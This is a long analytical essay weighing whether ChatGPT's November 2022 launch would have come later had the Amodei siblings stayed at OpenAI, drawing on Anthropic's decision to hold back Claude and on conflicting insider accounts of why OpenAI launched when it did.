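# Would ChatGPT have launched later than November 2022 if Dario and Daniela Amodei had stayed at OpenAI?

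## The people, the launch and what the question means

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Dario and Daniela Amodei, a brother and sister who had both held senior posts at OpenAI, had left at the end of 2020 and founded a rival company, Anthropic, with colleagues who left at about the same time. Would ChatGPT have come out later if the Amodeis had stayed?

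Two facts suggest that ChatGPT would have launched later. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* that Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and that Dario decided not to release it. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI then rushed ChatGPT out that November after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. The siblings therefore seem likely to have delayed a launch if they had stayed, and OpenAI seems to have hurried because of the company they left to start. Both inferences are uncertain, because Dario may not have had the power to delay a launch at OpenAI, where he wasn't chief executive, and OpenAI may well have been worried about other rivals too.

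### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its training data included digitised books, websites and Wikipedia entries, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may produce more questions, because lists of questions are also common in text.

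Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual remedy. People compare a model's answers and mark which they prefer, and further training moves the model towards the kind of answer people rate highly. Dario Amodei described it in much the same way in a Fortune interview, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), and added that the result can be opaque because the model ends up with something like the average opinion of a thousand raters.

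OpenAI (2022) described in its launch post how it applied the method to ChatGPT. Human trainers first used suggestions from a model to help write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained its model on these conversations. It then picked chatbot messages at random from conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how highly a person would rate an answer. Finally, it used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization to adjust the chatbot towards answers with higher estimated ratings. OpenAI went through this process several times.

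Most of the technology behind ChatGPT was already familiar inside OpenAI. The company used the same methods as for InstructGPT, its earlier model for following written instructions, but collected the data slightly differently. It adapted ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Developers could already use GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, which lets their software send text to a model and get text back. On 30 November, the general public gained a free chat window and a version of the model that could handle follow-up questions and admit mistakes.

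OpenAI called the release a "research preview", a free public trial from which it hoped to gather feedback and learn the system's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI's post lists the system's faults, beginning with plausible but wrong answers. Users could report bad answers in the chat window, and OpenAI ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ChatGPT an "early demo of what's possible" on launch day, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. VentureBeat covered it the same day as another part of the GPT-3.5 series, alongside davinci-003, a new model for developers.

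The modest label has some bearing on the launch date. A company can bring a preview forward at short notice much more easily than a finished product, because it has promised users so little. It can also delay a preview without breaking a promise.

Altman reported that ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Few people would now care who might have delayed ChatGPT if it had remained the small trial that its label implied.

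### The Amodeis and the departures of 2020

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became vice president of research. When OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on 29 December 2020, it credited him with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and said he had co-led its research direction with Ilya Sutskever. Kahn (2025) recounts in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that he also helped formulate the "scaling laws", the empirical finding that performance improves predictably with larger models, more data and more computing power. The World Economic Forum's biography, *Dario Amodei*, also lists him as a co-inventor of RLHF.

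That biography also calls Dario a co-creator of ChatGPT, which is fair only in the sense that ChatGPT builds on work he did or led before 2021. He left OpenAI nearly two years before the launch, and the launch post's acknowledgements list many people but neither him nor Daniela.

Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018 from the payments company Stripe. She managed the team during the development of GPT-2, moved into safety and policy work, and was vice president of safety and policy when she left. Going by their job titles, Dario helped decide what OpenAI researched, and Daniela worked on whether the results were safe to use.

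In its announcement OpenAI named only Dario and referred to "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" who would join him. Anthropic's founders number seven. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, the company counts the two Amodeis and five other co-founders, and all seven left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*. The other five are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. (Some lists add an eighth, Ben Mann.)

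Dario told Fortune that his group believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give the models good values, so safety work was needed too. The members trusted one another and wanted to work together. Kahn adds that they left partly because they were concerned that OpenAI was putting too much weight on commercial products. There was also a personal side, which the siblings have stressed less. The Decoder, summarising the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, describes a long conflict between Dario and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, which escalated over control of the language-model projects.

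In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had put Mira Murati, who had led the rollout of its API, in charge of research, product and partnerships, and that it wanted to integrate research, product and safety more closely. That reorganisation might have been different if Dario had stayed as vice president of research. OpenAI also said that the departing group's project would probably focus less on product development and more on research, so at the end of 2020 it did not publicly expect the departures to produce a competitor in chatbots.

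### From the departures to Claude

Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, retells the company's side of the following two years, and most of the Anthropic dates below come from that account.

- December 2020: Dario tells colleagues at a staff meeting that he is leaving. OpenAI announces it on the 29th.
- January 2021: The founders set up Anthropic. (Writers who date the company to 2020 are counting from the departures.)
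- Early 2022: OpenAI finishes training the GPT-3.5 model on which it will build ChatGPT.
- April 2022: Anthropic raises $580 million in a funding round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.
- Summer 2022: Anthropic, with about 50 staff, finishes training Claude and holds it back.
- 11 November 2022: FTX files for bankruptcy.
- Mid-November 2022: Talk spreads inside OpenAI that Anthropic will soon release a chatbot.
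- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, its next model, on the 14th. In the same month Anthropic formally introduces Claude, which partners including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo have been testing for months.

### Who stays

The stay scenario is the imagined history in which the Amodeis do not leave OpenAI at the end of 2020. It has two versions, which can lead to different answers.

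In the narrow version of the question, only the two siblings stay. Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah could still leave, and they or others might still found a rival company. If that company had a chatbot in testing by late 2022, people at OpenAI could hear much the same talk in the same month and react in the same way. The Amodeis' presence would then have to change the launch date in some other way, such as by influencing the decision to launch.

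In the wide version, all of Anthropic's future founders stay and Anthropic never exists. OpenAI then has one less reason to hurry, because there is no Anthropic chatbot to worry about. But it also keeps seven experienced people instead of two. They are cautious about releases, but their skill at building language models might have given OpenAI a good chatbot sooner. These changes may not all move the launch date in the same direction.

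The wording "if the Amodeis had stayed" fits the narrow version, since it mentions only the siblings, but the history fits the wide one better. Dario has said the group's members trusted each other and wanted to work together, and Singh describes him and six colleagues celebrating their last day at OpenAI on a joint video call. People who left together might well have stayed together if their leaders had stayed. This is a guess about seven people's loyalties, however, and one or two of them could have had their own reasons to leave.

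Both versions also leave open why the siblings stay. If OpenAI had persuaded Dario by giving him firm control over the language models, he would have strongly influenced any decision about a chatbot in 2022. If he had stayed and put up with the quarrels, he might have kept his title but lost most of his influence. The public record contains no offer that nearly changed his mind, so there is no obvious way to choose between these scenarios, and the answer to the main question may depend on which one the reader assumes.

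### What counts as a delay

"Delayed" means launched later than 30 November 2022. An earlier launch is a real possibility if the founders' technical skill would have sped up the work. Even a one-week slip counts as a delay, though hardly anyone would have noticed it, so the length of a delay matters as well as whether there was one.

"Launch" here means the day OpenAI opens a general-purpose chatbot to any member of the public who signs up. Earlier access for partners or developers doesn't count. Anthropic's partners were using Claude months before its formal introduction, and developers had GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT existed, so counting such access would make both companies' launches earlier than the dates usually given.

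OpenAI had considered launching a chatbot with GPT-4. If it had skipped the November preview and waited for that model, its first public chatbot would have arrived in the spring of 2023 or later, more capable and perhaps under another name. ChatGPT as we know it, the free preview built on GPT-3.5, would arguably never have launched. That still counts as a delay here, because OpenAI's first public chatbot would have come later.

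The Amodeis' staying could have moved the date by four routes:

- Restraint from inside: as senior executives, the siblings might have argued against a public chatbot, or insisted on more testing before its release.
- No Anthropic to fear: if Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI would have heard no talk of an Anthropic chatbot and would have had one reason fewer to hurry.
- More technical talent: OpenAI would have kept people who had built its language models, and might have had a chatbot ready sooner.
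- Other rivals as triggers: a different company, such as Google's DeepMind with its chatbot Sparrow, might have supplied the trigger, meaning an event that moves a company to release a product earlier than it had planned.

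## The chatbot that Anthropic held back in 2022

The idea that the Amodeis would have restrained OpenAI from inside rests mostly on Dario's decision at Anthropic to hold Claude back in 2022. He and the company have since explained that decision several times, in ways that don't quite match. One explanation weighs heavily against launching ChatGPT, while another might have allowed it.

### What Anthropic and Dario have said

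The earliest explanation is two sentences in Anthropic's long essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023). The company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. It said it had since begun deploying Claude, now that the gap was smaller between Claude and the "public state of the art", meaning the best AI already available to the public.

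Both sentences come from a passage about capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Anthropic said there that it rarely published such work because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful even about demonstrating advanced abilities. Elsewhere in the essay, it warned that fast progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems, but it didn't connect that warning to Claude or mention any commercial sacrifice. The essay came out six days before Anthropic introduced Claude as a product, when the company had an interest in looking both capable and careful.

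Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile dates the decision to the summer of 2022. Dario told TIME, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", a line that Singh quotes. Singh also describes a debate on the company's Slack over whether to release the chatbot. Some employees wanted to wait because they feared that Claude's success would lead other labs to rush out their own chatbots, and that everyone would then spend less time testing later models. According to Singh, Dario shared enough of this fear to hold Claude back.

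Dario gave a fuller account in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. After another company released a chatbot, he decided that the race had begun anyway, and Anthropic felt free to release its own. He thought the delay had "probably" gained the world a few months, but called it "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

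By October 2026 Anthropic was also addressing investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's share prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five days before the filing, however, Dario had publicly listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI (The Next Web, *Dario Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety*, 2026). A month later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company had many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

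Anthropic makes the sacrifice sound larger or smaller depending on the audience. That isn't sinister, because a company has good reason to stress its sacrifices to critics and say less about them to people who are about to buy its shares. Singh writes that the founders told investors there was one decision they were prepared to make again, and he seems to mean holding a model back.

The dates vary too. Anthropic's essay says the model was trained in the spring, while TIME and Singh place the decision in the summer. Both can be right, because companies keep training a chatbot after its first version works, and a company might well have a model for some months before anyone seriously considers releasing it. But the choice of date affects how long Anthropic held Claude back. Spring 2022 was six to nine months before ChatGPT, and summer was three to six. Dario's "few months" fits the summer date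 better, which makes sense if a release only became practical then.

### Who could use Claude, and when

Before ChatGPT appeared, Claude was a research tool for Anthropic's own staff. Partners got access afterwards, but the exact date is unclear. One reader commented on *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a copy of the company's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers). Writing from memory, the reader put Claude's limited deployment about two months after FTX's bankruptcy, which would be January 2023. That date is consistent with the months of testing that Singh describes.

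Anthropic formally introduced Claude in March 2023, at the same time as OpenAI presented GPT-4, which drew most of the attention. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* reports that Claude was still in a closed beta, open only to people Anthropic let in. They could use it through a web page or an API. Some members of the public could already use Claude in the products of Anthropic's partners, who had built it in during the preceding weeks.

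Outside testers thought well of Claude. The contracts company Robin AI found it "very confident" at drafting and summarising. Scale, which prepares data for AI developers, compared it with ChatGPT at length and judged it a serious competitor. Scale preferred Claude's writing and found it more fun, but Claude made more coding mistakes, and both chatbots were poor at logic and mathematics. These reviews are only indirect evidence about the Claude of 2022, since Anthropic had several more months to improve it, but they make it more plausible that the version the company held back was already good.

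Unlike ChatGPT, Claude still wasn't open to the general public in March 2023. Anthropic opened its website, claude.ai, to users in the United States and Britain that July, more than seven months after ChatGPT came out.

Fear of starting a race can explain why Anthropic held Claude back until ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, but not why it took another seven months to open Claude to everyone. By Dario's own account, the race had already started and Anthropic was free to release its model. Something else must also have delayed the release, such as a shortage of staff or computing power, an unfinished product or a more general caution about releasing it to the public. That obstacle had probably existed in the summer of 2022 as well.

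### How much of the delay was restraint?

A company of 50 people would have struggled to keep a popular public chatbot running, deal with misuse and answer complaints. The Decoder estimated from a scientific paper that Claude's underlying model was about as large as GPT-3, so each reply would also have needed a good deal of computation. Anthropic had raised about $700 million by The Decoder's count and could have afforded a small trial, but that is roughly what it ran in early 2023, with a cap on the number of users.

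Anthropic may also have ended the delay partly because it needed money. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum asked in 2023 why Anthropic was deploying Claude, since this seemed only to intensify the race. One wrote that if the purpose was to pay for safety research, the company should say so. Another doubted that Anthropic needed the money, and a third pointed out that FTX, its biggest funder, had recently gone bankrupt and that Google had then invested $300 million. Anthropic had lost its main backer and its reason for secrecy in the same month, so we can't tell from the timing of Claude's deployment which mattered more.

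A gap of half a year between training a model and selling it to the public was ordinary in 2022. OpenAI had its GPT-3.5 model at roughly the time Anthropic trained Claude, and it too went for months without a public chatbot. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*, a reprinted Reuters story from June 2026, reports that some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant" during this time and that the company considered a launch in March 2023. Nobody credits OpenAI with restraint for those months, and Anthropic's delay stands out only because of the reason it gave.

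For that reason, nearly all the testimony comes from the people it makes look good. TIME's account draws on an interview with Dario. Reuters cited what "Anthropic later said" for both the training date and the decision to hold Claude back. Singh narrates the Slack debate without attributing it to anyone. Outsiders confirm only part of the story. Four people told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and Anthropic's technical papers from that year also describe chat assistants. There is little doubt that Claude existed before ChatGPT and that the public couldn't use it, but Anthropic's reason for holding it back is less certain.

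Some of the best support for the motive comes from a critic with no wish to flatter Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a long attack on the company's ethics, accuses its leaders of having given early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. It argues that they later broke with this by releasing Claude 3 Opus and other models that Anthropic itself described as advancing the frontier, and that they never clearly acknowledged the change. If Anthropic's leaders really were telling people early on that they wouldn't go first, then they didn't make up their explanation for the 2022 decision after ChatGPT became famous.

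The critic's complaint also weakens the episode as evidence that the Amodeis would have delayed ChatGPT. Anthropic dropped its 2022 policy within two years, once it had a business to run, so the policy looks more like a judgement about circumstances than a fixed trait of the founders. OpenAI already had a business in 2022, so the Amodeis might have judged differently there.

Holding Claude back was also less of a commercial sacrifice than it now seems. In the summer of 2022 nobody could have known how popular a chatbot would become, and even OpenAI released ChatGPT as only a research preview. Singh's account does suggest that some Anthropic employees had high expectations, since their whole worry was that Claude would be a success. Even so, Dario was turning down an uncertain opportunity, which is easier than turning down a consumer market already known to be enormous.

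The stated motive may still be true. Anthropic wrote about races in March 2023, soon after the events, and as a start-up that needed investors and attention, it had a real incentive to show off its best product. Dario was probably worried about a race, and the practical difficulties made it easier to hold the chatbot back.

### Applying the decision to OpenAI

The argument for a later launch if the Amodeis had stayed is that Dario faced the same kind of decision about the same kind of product in 2022, and he chose to wait. He has made similar choices since. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks, according to The Next Web. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Dario said Anthropic had probably lost a large part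 of a lead of several months by waiting. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reported that in November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

In all of these cases Dario was running the company. He was already Anthropic's chief executive in 2022 and could settle the Slack debate himself, while at OpenAI he would have needed to persuade Sam Altman. Anthropic's founders have since taken care to keep that control. When the company filed to sell shares in 2026, it planned to give the seven of them a special class of stock with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders.

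Anthropic also had no customers to disappoint by waiting. It had no product on the market in 2022, and according to The Decoder, its founders had no concrete business model when they set it up. OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020, and developers were building businesses on them. An executive there who argued for delay would have had to oppose colleagues whose job was to bring in revenue, and explain why a chat window was dangerous when the API behind it was already open.

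The difference between Anthropic's explanations matters here. In March 2023, the company said it would deploy Claude once the public had access to something nearly as good. If the Amodeis had applied this test to ChatGPT, the launch might have passed, because ChatGPT was an adapted version of GPT-3.5 and was only slightly ahead of what was already public, at least if one counts models available to developers.

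Dario's 2026 explanation leads to a different conclusion. If the test is whether a release will make other companies hurry, a free chatbot for the general public is far riskier than an API, even with the same model behind it, because millions of people will try it and rival executives will notice. By that test, OpenAI should have waited. The two tests give different answers for ChatGPT, but they gave the same answer for Claude in the summer of 2022, when Anthropic believed it had something better than the public could get. So we can't tell from Anthropic's behaviour which test Dario was using.

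The delay that the arms-race test could cause is also limited, because the test only rules out going first. Dario's objection lapsed once, in his words, "someone else did". An OpenAI that followed his reasoning would have held ChatGPT back only until another company released a comparable chatbot.

Some of Dario's views also favour launching. He has argued for a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. In his November 2026 essay he acknowledged a tension in this strategy: it works best for the company in the lead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic was a small newcomer in 2022, which made it easy to resolve the tension by waiting. At OpenAI, the siblings would have been senior figures at the company with the world's most prominent language models. They might have decided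 that it was better for OpenAI to release the first popular chatbot carefully than to leave the job to someone less careful. This is speculation, but it uses only arguments that Dario has made.

### Whether word of Claude leaked

Anthropic may not have kept Claude from OpenAI, even though it withheld it from the public. When the company published its essay in March 2023, readers on a forum popular with AI safety researchers argued about how much credit Anthropic deserved. One complained that OpenAI and Anthropic, both supposedly concerned with safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other. Another replied that Anthropic had earned some credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, because a release would probably have brought it a lot of investment and publicity.

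A third commenter wasn't so sure, and suggested that Claude's abilities might have leaked to OpenAI employees. This commenter's best guess was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone saw or heard about a demo of Claude and was very impressed. The commenter had only about 30% confidence in this guess because there were many other possibilities. If it was right, holding Claude back had done little to prevent a race.

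The reader who had defended Anthropic answered that both things could be true, and ranked five ways to behave by how much each speeds up AI development, from least to most:

1. Build nothing.
2. Build something and keep it completely secret.
3. Build something that competitors find out about.
4. Build something and create public excitement with demos.
5. Build something and release it to users and customers.

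Anthropic could then deserve credit for stopping short of a release and still have contributed to the race. The defender added that OpenAI, not Anthropic, had decided to release ChatGPT. Others objected that an action can be very bad even when worse ones were available. One asked how much a competitor needs to learn. Sometimes it's enough to hear that a thing is possible, because the way to do it is obvious once somebody has succeeded. In other cases the achievement depends on a clever trick, which a competitor who knows only the result may need a long time to work out.

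A chatbot was a fairly obvious thing to build in 2022, at least for OpenAI, which already had GPT-3.5 and the training methods. Its staff could have learned little about how to build one from hearing about Claude, but they could have learned that a rival was about to release one first.

Evidence published since then points the same way. The rumours that hurried OpenAI in November 2022 show that news of Claude had got out. But Daily Sabah's account of them doesn't mention a demo or anyone at OpenAI who had tried Claude, and it describes assistant projects already under way there before the rumours arrived. The commenter's 30% looks too high for the claim that a demo of Claude inspired ChatGPT's development, and too low for the weaker claim that news of Claude affected when ChatGPT came out.

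On the commenter's scale, Anthropic was aiming for complete secrecy and ended up one step further along. This affects Dario's estimate that the world gained a few months. He was comparing what happened with a history in which Anthropic released Claude in 2022. The wide version of the stay scenario requires a comparison with a history in which there was no Anthropic, and no Claude for anyone at OpenAI to hear about. If the rumours brought OpenAI's chatbot forward from March 2023 to November 2022, the world lost between three and four months, about as much time as Anthropic had gained by holding Claude back since the summer.

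## What OpenAI insiders say about why ChatGPT was released when it was

Talk of an Anthropic chatbot may have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. Most of the evidence about what happened inside the company in the second half of November 2022 comes from people who worked there. Some of them told reporters anonymously that the company hurried because it feared a rival's chatbot. Others, speaking under their own names, talk about user feedback, prototypes that didn't work out and the approaching holidays, and say very little about rivals.

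### The anonymous accounts

Kevin Roose of The New York Times published the first of the anonymous accounts in February 2023, in a column that the Khaleej Times reprinted. Citing three people with knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings, he wrote that an executive told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a free public chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" within two weeks. The order confused some employees. Staff had spent the year preparing GPT-4, which was nearly ready, and expected to release it in early 2023 with a few chatbots that would let people try it.

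According to the same people, the top executives had changed their minds. Some of them worried that "rival companies" would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that quickly releasing a chatbot with an older model would bring in feedback they could use to improve GPT-4. So OpenAI updated a chatbot it had never released. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after the decision, so the decision was made around 17 November.

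Roose doesn't say which rivals the executives had in mind. Near the end of the column, he mentions that Anthropic was reportedly trying to raise $300 million, as a sign of how the race was heating up after ChatGPT, but he doesn't link Anthropic to the launch. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment.

Anthropic first appeared in accounts of the launch in November 2023, when Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* in The Atlantic. They reported that word had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that the leadership then told employees to launch one within weeks. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they write that the launch was so quiet that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice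 it. Some who noticed bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

Hao interviewed about 260 people, without OpenAI's cooperation, for her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* notes that The Atlantic's adaptation alone drew on more than 90 current and former employees. In the book, Hao again writes that a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot led OpenAI's executives to stop waiting for GPT-4 and release one built on GPT-3.5. Anthropic did have a chatbot, but Hao adds that it was not planning an imminent release, which fits Anthropic's own account of holding Claude back.

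Reuters gave the most detailed version in June 2026, in a story republished in full by Inside Retail. According to its four unnamed sources, OpenAI had considered launching a "super-assistant" with GPT-4 in March 2023, and co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. In mid-November the rumours about Anthropic reached Altman, and he told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. One of the four recalled the sudden feeling that "we got to ship this in two weeks". Schulman didn't respond to Reuters, and OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

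The story became more specific over those three years. Roose reported that "top executives" feared "rival companies" and gave up a plan for "early 2023", while Reuters reported that Altman feared Anthropic and gave up a plan for March. Reporters may have learned more in the meantime. But people also fill gaps in their memories with what they learned later. The March date may be such a case, because GPT-4 came out that month and Altman himself remembers planning for January.

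### The accounts with names attached

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his account before Roose's column appeared. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports that a team began building the chatbot in early 2022 to improve OpenAI's language models. Conversation suited their training method because people chatting with a model constantly show whether its answers are any good. The first testers were unenthusiastic. According to Brockman, they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but this also went badly, partly because it lacked the right data. Releasing the general chatbot was almost a "Hail Mary", and Brockman admitted he had doubted it would work.

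Brockman was blunter with Forbes the following month, saying "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Forbes wrote that Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn to concentrate on the specialised alternatives. They reversed course in November, after the alternatives had failed to catch on inside the company and while Stable Diffusion, a rival firm's image generator, was drawing interest to AI. This is the closest Brockman's account comes to mentioning competition, and the link to Stable Diffusion appears in Forbes's narration, not in a quotation from him.

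MIT Technology Review interviewed four of the people who built ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in March 2023. They stressed feedback, and the article describes the release as partly an attempt to fix the system's flaws with the public's help. Liam Fedus, one of the scientists, said they hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Schulman said he had expected the chatbot to gain a following, but nothing like the popularity it reached.

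Altman gave his fullest account in March 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He said OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot even before it opened its API in 2020, but didn't think its models were good enough. Later it noticed that developers liked to chat with the models on a page meant for testing them. By the autumn of 2022 OpenAI had GPT-4 and planned to launch a chatbot with it. Most of the staff were so used to GPT-4 that GPT-3.5 seemed poor to them, and they feared that nobody would care about a chatbot built on it.

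Altman and a few others had begun to worry about giving the public GPT-4 and a chat window on the same day. Altman thought it would feel as though a machine had passed the Turing test, which tests whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation. He wanted to lessen the shock by releasing the chat window first, with the weaker model. Most people at the company were against it, but he finally said, "Let's do it." OpenAI still expected to launch GPT-4 in January, so he wanted the chat preview out "before the holidays".

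Nobody in that account worries about Anthropic. Altman also dated the decision to shortly after Thanksgiving (24 November), which would leave at most five days to prepare the launch, though he was unsure of the date. He recalled coming back from a holiday to find the team ready to launch, and immediately rejecting the name "Chat with GPT-3.5". If the team was ready by then, it had presumably been told to launch before he left, so he may have confused the decision with the launch.

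Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, remembers a slightly longer preparation. On Lenny's Podcast (*Nick Turley*, August 2025), he recalls saying, "In 10 days, we're going to ship this thing," which puts the decision at about 20 November, close to Roose's date. Turley attributes the launch to two problems with OpenAI's existing product for developers. OpenAI couldn't change a model quickly without breaking its customers' apps, and it heard about users' problems only through the developers, so it wanted a direct relationship with the public.

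A group of volunteers had therefore spent a couple of months on prototypes built with GPT-4, including a bot that joined meetings and a coding tool. Whenever they tested one, people wanted to use it for all sorts of other tasks. The group eventually "ran out of patience" with specialised products and decided to release something open-ended to see how people would use it. Turley expected to collect the data over the holidays and then shut the service down.

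In the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), Turley and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, describe doubts that lasted until the launch. The night before, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Staff discussed whether two more weeks of training would improve the model. They launched without a record of past conversations, which became the first feature users requested. The approaching holidays were a "natural forcing function" for releasing something.

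Two former directors have described the launch under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Helen Toner testified in May 2026 that the board learned of ChatGPT from social media, the Daily Journal reported. She had said the same on a podcast two years earlier (Fortune, 2024). Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Neither woman is neutral, since Toner took part in Altman's brief removal in 2023, and Zilis works for a Musk company and has four children with him. Still, their testimony is consistent with the other accounts, in which a small group made the decision quickly. It doesn't establish why the executives chose November, because directors who heard about the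 launch from Twitter weren't there when the executives discussed it.

The main accounts give these reasons:

| Who gives the account | Where | Reason for the launch or its date | Is Anthropic named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed people, 2023 | The New York Times, reprinted in Khaleej Times | Rivals might release chatbots first; feedback would help GPT-4 | No |
| Unnamed employees, 2023 | The Atlantic | Anthropic was developing a chatbot | Yes |
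| Hao's interviewees, 2025 | *Empire of AI* | Anthropic would supposedly release a chatbot soon | Yes |
| Four unnamed people, 2026 | Reuters, reprinted in Inside Retail | Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Altman | Yes |
| Greg Brockman, 2023 | Kahn | Specialised chatbots had failed | No |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | Stratechery | The public should meet chat before GPT-4, and before the holidays | No |
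| Nick Turley, 2025 | Lenny's Podcast | OpenAI wanted to learn from users as soon as possible | No |

### How far the anonymous reports confirm one another

Four reports based on unnamed insiders are weaker evidence than four independent confirmations. Hao co-wrote the Atlantic article while already working on her book, as Tech Policy Press mentions, so those two come from a single line of reporting. Reuters published a year after the book, and its sources could have read it. OpenAI had only around 375 employees in early 2023, by Altman's count, and few of them would have heard executives discuss a competitor. The same few people may have talked to all the reporters, and some may only have repeated what a colleague told them.

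For this reason Roose's column is the most valuable of the four, even though it is the vaguest about the rival. He published it about two months after the launch, before anyone had written the popular history of OpenAI and Anthropic as a feud. Reuters told the ChatGPT story at the top of an article about that feud, as both companies were preparing to sell shares, and a reporter writing about a rivalry naturally looks for events it caused.

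Roose's sources were also right about the details we can check against later interviews. Altman and Turley both confirmed the clumsy original name and the very short deadline. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI had planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4 and that some staff had doubts, and Turley confirmed that the company wanted feedback. The fear of rivals is the only important part of Roose's account that neither man mentions.

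Roose's three sources were accurate about so much else that they probably didn't invent the fear of rivals, but they may have inferred it. Any employee could see the order arrive, but only those who took part in the discussion could know why the executives gave it, and Roose doesn't say whether his sources took part. Staff surprised by the order could easily have guessed that the executives feared a competitor.

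The reports also disagree about who was in charge. Roose describes several executives, only some of whom worried about rivals, while Reuters says Altman reacted to the rumour and gave the order. Altman agrees that the decision was his, and Turley speaks as if he set the ten-day deadline himself. These accounts are compatible if Altman decided to launch and Turley set the schedule. But if the push came mostly from Turley's impatience to learn from users, the rumour mattered less than Reuters suggests.

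### Why OpenAI's staff might leave Anthropic out

OpenAI's executives had an obvious reason not to mention a race. The company says it exists to make advanced AI safe and beneficial, and critics were already calling ChatGPT's release reckless. It is much easier to say that OpenAI launched a research preview to learn than that it rushed one out because former colleagues might release one first. Admitting the rush would be even more embarrassing if the tip was wrong, as Hao reports.

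Altman took care over how the launch looked. When Brockman tweeted in December 2022 that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, thinking it unwise to advertise such rapid growth, according to two people quoted by Roose. If Altman had been afraid of Anthropic, he would be unlikely to volunteer it.

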